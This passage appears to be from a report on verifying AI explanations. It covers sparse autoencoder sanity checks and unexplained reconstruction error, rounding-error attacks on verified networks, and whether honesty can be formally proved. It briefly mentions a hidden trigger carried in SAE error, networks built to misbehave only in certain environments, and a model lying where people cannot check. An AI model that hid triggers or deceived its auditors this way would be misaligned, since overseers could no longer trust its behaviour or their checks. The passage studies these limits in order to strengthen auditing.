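In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested how much the standard scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depend on learning the right features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, then trained four types of SAE on them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance. But three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43 percent.

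One study compared ordinary SAEs, on real language models, with versions in which some components stayed at or near their random starting values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. But the constrained versions were still partly trained. The loosest only had to keep each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value, so training could determine up to 36 percent of the direction's squared length. The comparison therefore doesn't show that trained SAEs find nothing real, but it does show that a good score is weak evidence that they have found the model's own features.

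Another SAE may not find the same feature, even if that feature is important to the model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much removing them hurt the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

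### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

An SAE rebuilds an activation $x$ only approximately. Leaving out a constant,

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i+e(x)$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $e$ is the remainder. Detection and fuzzing test claims about $f_i$, and steering tests what happens when $f_i$ changes. None of them tests a claim about $e$. Every feature in a dictionary could have a perfect description while the remainder carried the signal for a hidden trigger.

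The usual measure of what is missing can make the remainder look tiny. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96 percent of the variance in its activations. But about 99.9 percent of that variance lay along a single direction, because of a few enormous values in the activations. The SAEs copied this direction almost perfectly and left 33 percent of all the other variance unexplained. If the dominant direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variance,

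$$\text{unexplained overall}\approx(1-w)\times\text{unexplained elsewhere}$$

so here 33 percent of roughly 0.1 percent shrinks to 0.04 percent.

Across the models tested, such SAEs left 12 to 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The size of the distortion varied among SAEs released by other developers. The unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the overall unexplained share for Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02 to 1.05 times for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. For Qwen-Scope the ratio was 98.8, but it fell to about 1.03 without the most extreme activations, which its developers had excluded from training.

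The dominant direction also explains why many features failed to recur. An SAE can build this direction from many combinations of features, and each training run produces a different combination. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training, the share of top-50 features that recurred in affected models rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. The unexplained part shrank by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5 percent in the other models.

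Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) probably won't eliminate reconstruction error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of this error, and they suspect that this half includes features that larger SAEs would learn. In the middle layers, the other half stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew, with the number of active features held fixed. This second half also worsened the model's predictions in proportion to the size of the error. McDougall and colleagues list how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters in practice, as an open problem.

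Circuit tests can include the remainder as an extra node with no description. A circuit that passes only when such nodes are included relies on something nobody has explained. In the verb-agreement circuit, removing the nodes for the running total that all layers add to did far more damage than removing the ones for attention and MLP outputs. A commenter on the post suggested that removing them might put later layers in an unfamiliar state. One of the researchers replied that replacing the nodes' values with those from a different prompt also favoured the other verb form, which suggests that the nodes carry information about the prompt. These results are preliminary.

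### The tested model and the deployed one

If a developer fine-tunes or compresses a model after testing it, the explanations may no longer apply. Comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the weights from before and after would reveal the change. But identical weights can still give different outputs, because computers round numbers and the order of operations affects the rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$ gives 0, but $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ gives 1.

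Such differences can invalidate a proof. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how to construct images that exploit rounding errors to break the guarantees of verification software. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes how an attacker could design a network that misbehaves only in certain computing environments. A verifier that analyses the network in exact arithmetic would miss this, so the proof has to cover the arithmetic the deployed system uses. Networks that compute with whole numbers avoid the rounding problem.

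### Properties nobody can state formally

A proof can establish only a property that someone has written down. Writing the property down is easy for the small models that find the largest of four numbers, because the output should equal the largest input. But a proof that a model gets at least 95 percent of its answers right doesn't show that the model is honest, and there is no agreed formal definition of honesty that a proof could use instead.

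To prove that a model is honest, it is better to show that its answers match its beliefs than that it answers every question on a list correctly. A model could fail the second standard through an honest mistake, or meet it while lying about things people couldn't check. But proving that answers match beliefs requires a formula for reading beliefs from activations, and that formula would itself be an explanation of the network. If it picked out the wrong activations, the model could still be lying even though the proof was valid.

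The opposing view is that narrow properties can be specified and are worth proving anyway. For an image classifier, one can require that no small change to the pixels of a picture $x$ changes the answer:

$$\text{class}(x')=\text{class}(x)\quad\text{whenever }|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\text{ for every pixel }i$$

A company could require that a model never call a payment tool unless the input contains a valid confirmation code. A proof of this would rule out one kind of harm, whatever the model's motives. Explanations can also be useful without a formal definition of understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to practical tests, such as whether an explanation helps researchers remove knowledge from a model or build a more robust classifier.

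This view is most convincing when the harm must pass through a channel that a program can check, such as a payment tool. It is less convincing for manipulation or subtly bad advice, because nobody can write down which outputs count as either. Even a long list of proved properties would cover only the dangers people had thought to specify.

The table shows how each test shifts trust from the explainer to something else.

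| Test | What people no longer have to take on the explainer's word | What they have to trust instead |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations | That the description fits the feature's activity on the tested text | The judge, the choice of passages and the division into features |
| Predicting effects on the output | That changing the feature has the described effect | The judge, the prompts and the strength of the steering |
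| Reconstruction test | That the text carries information about the activation | That the second model reads the words as people do |
| Causal intervention | That the named parts affect the output as claimed | The choice of swaps, the ablation method and the map from the algorithm to the network |
| Planted answer | That the explainer can find mechanisms like the planted ones | The answer key, and the resemblance between planted and natural mechanisms |
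| Compact proof | That the guarantee holds | The theorem, the proof checker, the computer's arithmetic and the choice of property |
| Heuristic argument | That the estimate follows from the stated connections | That no important connection is missing |
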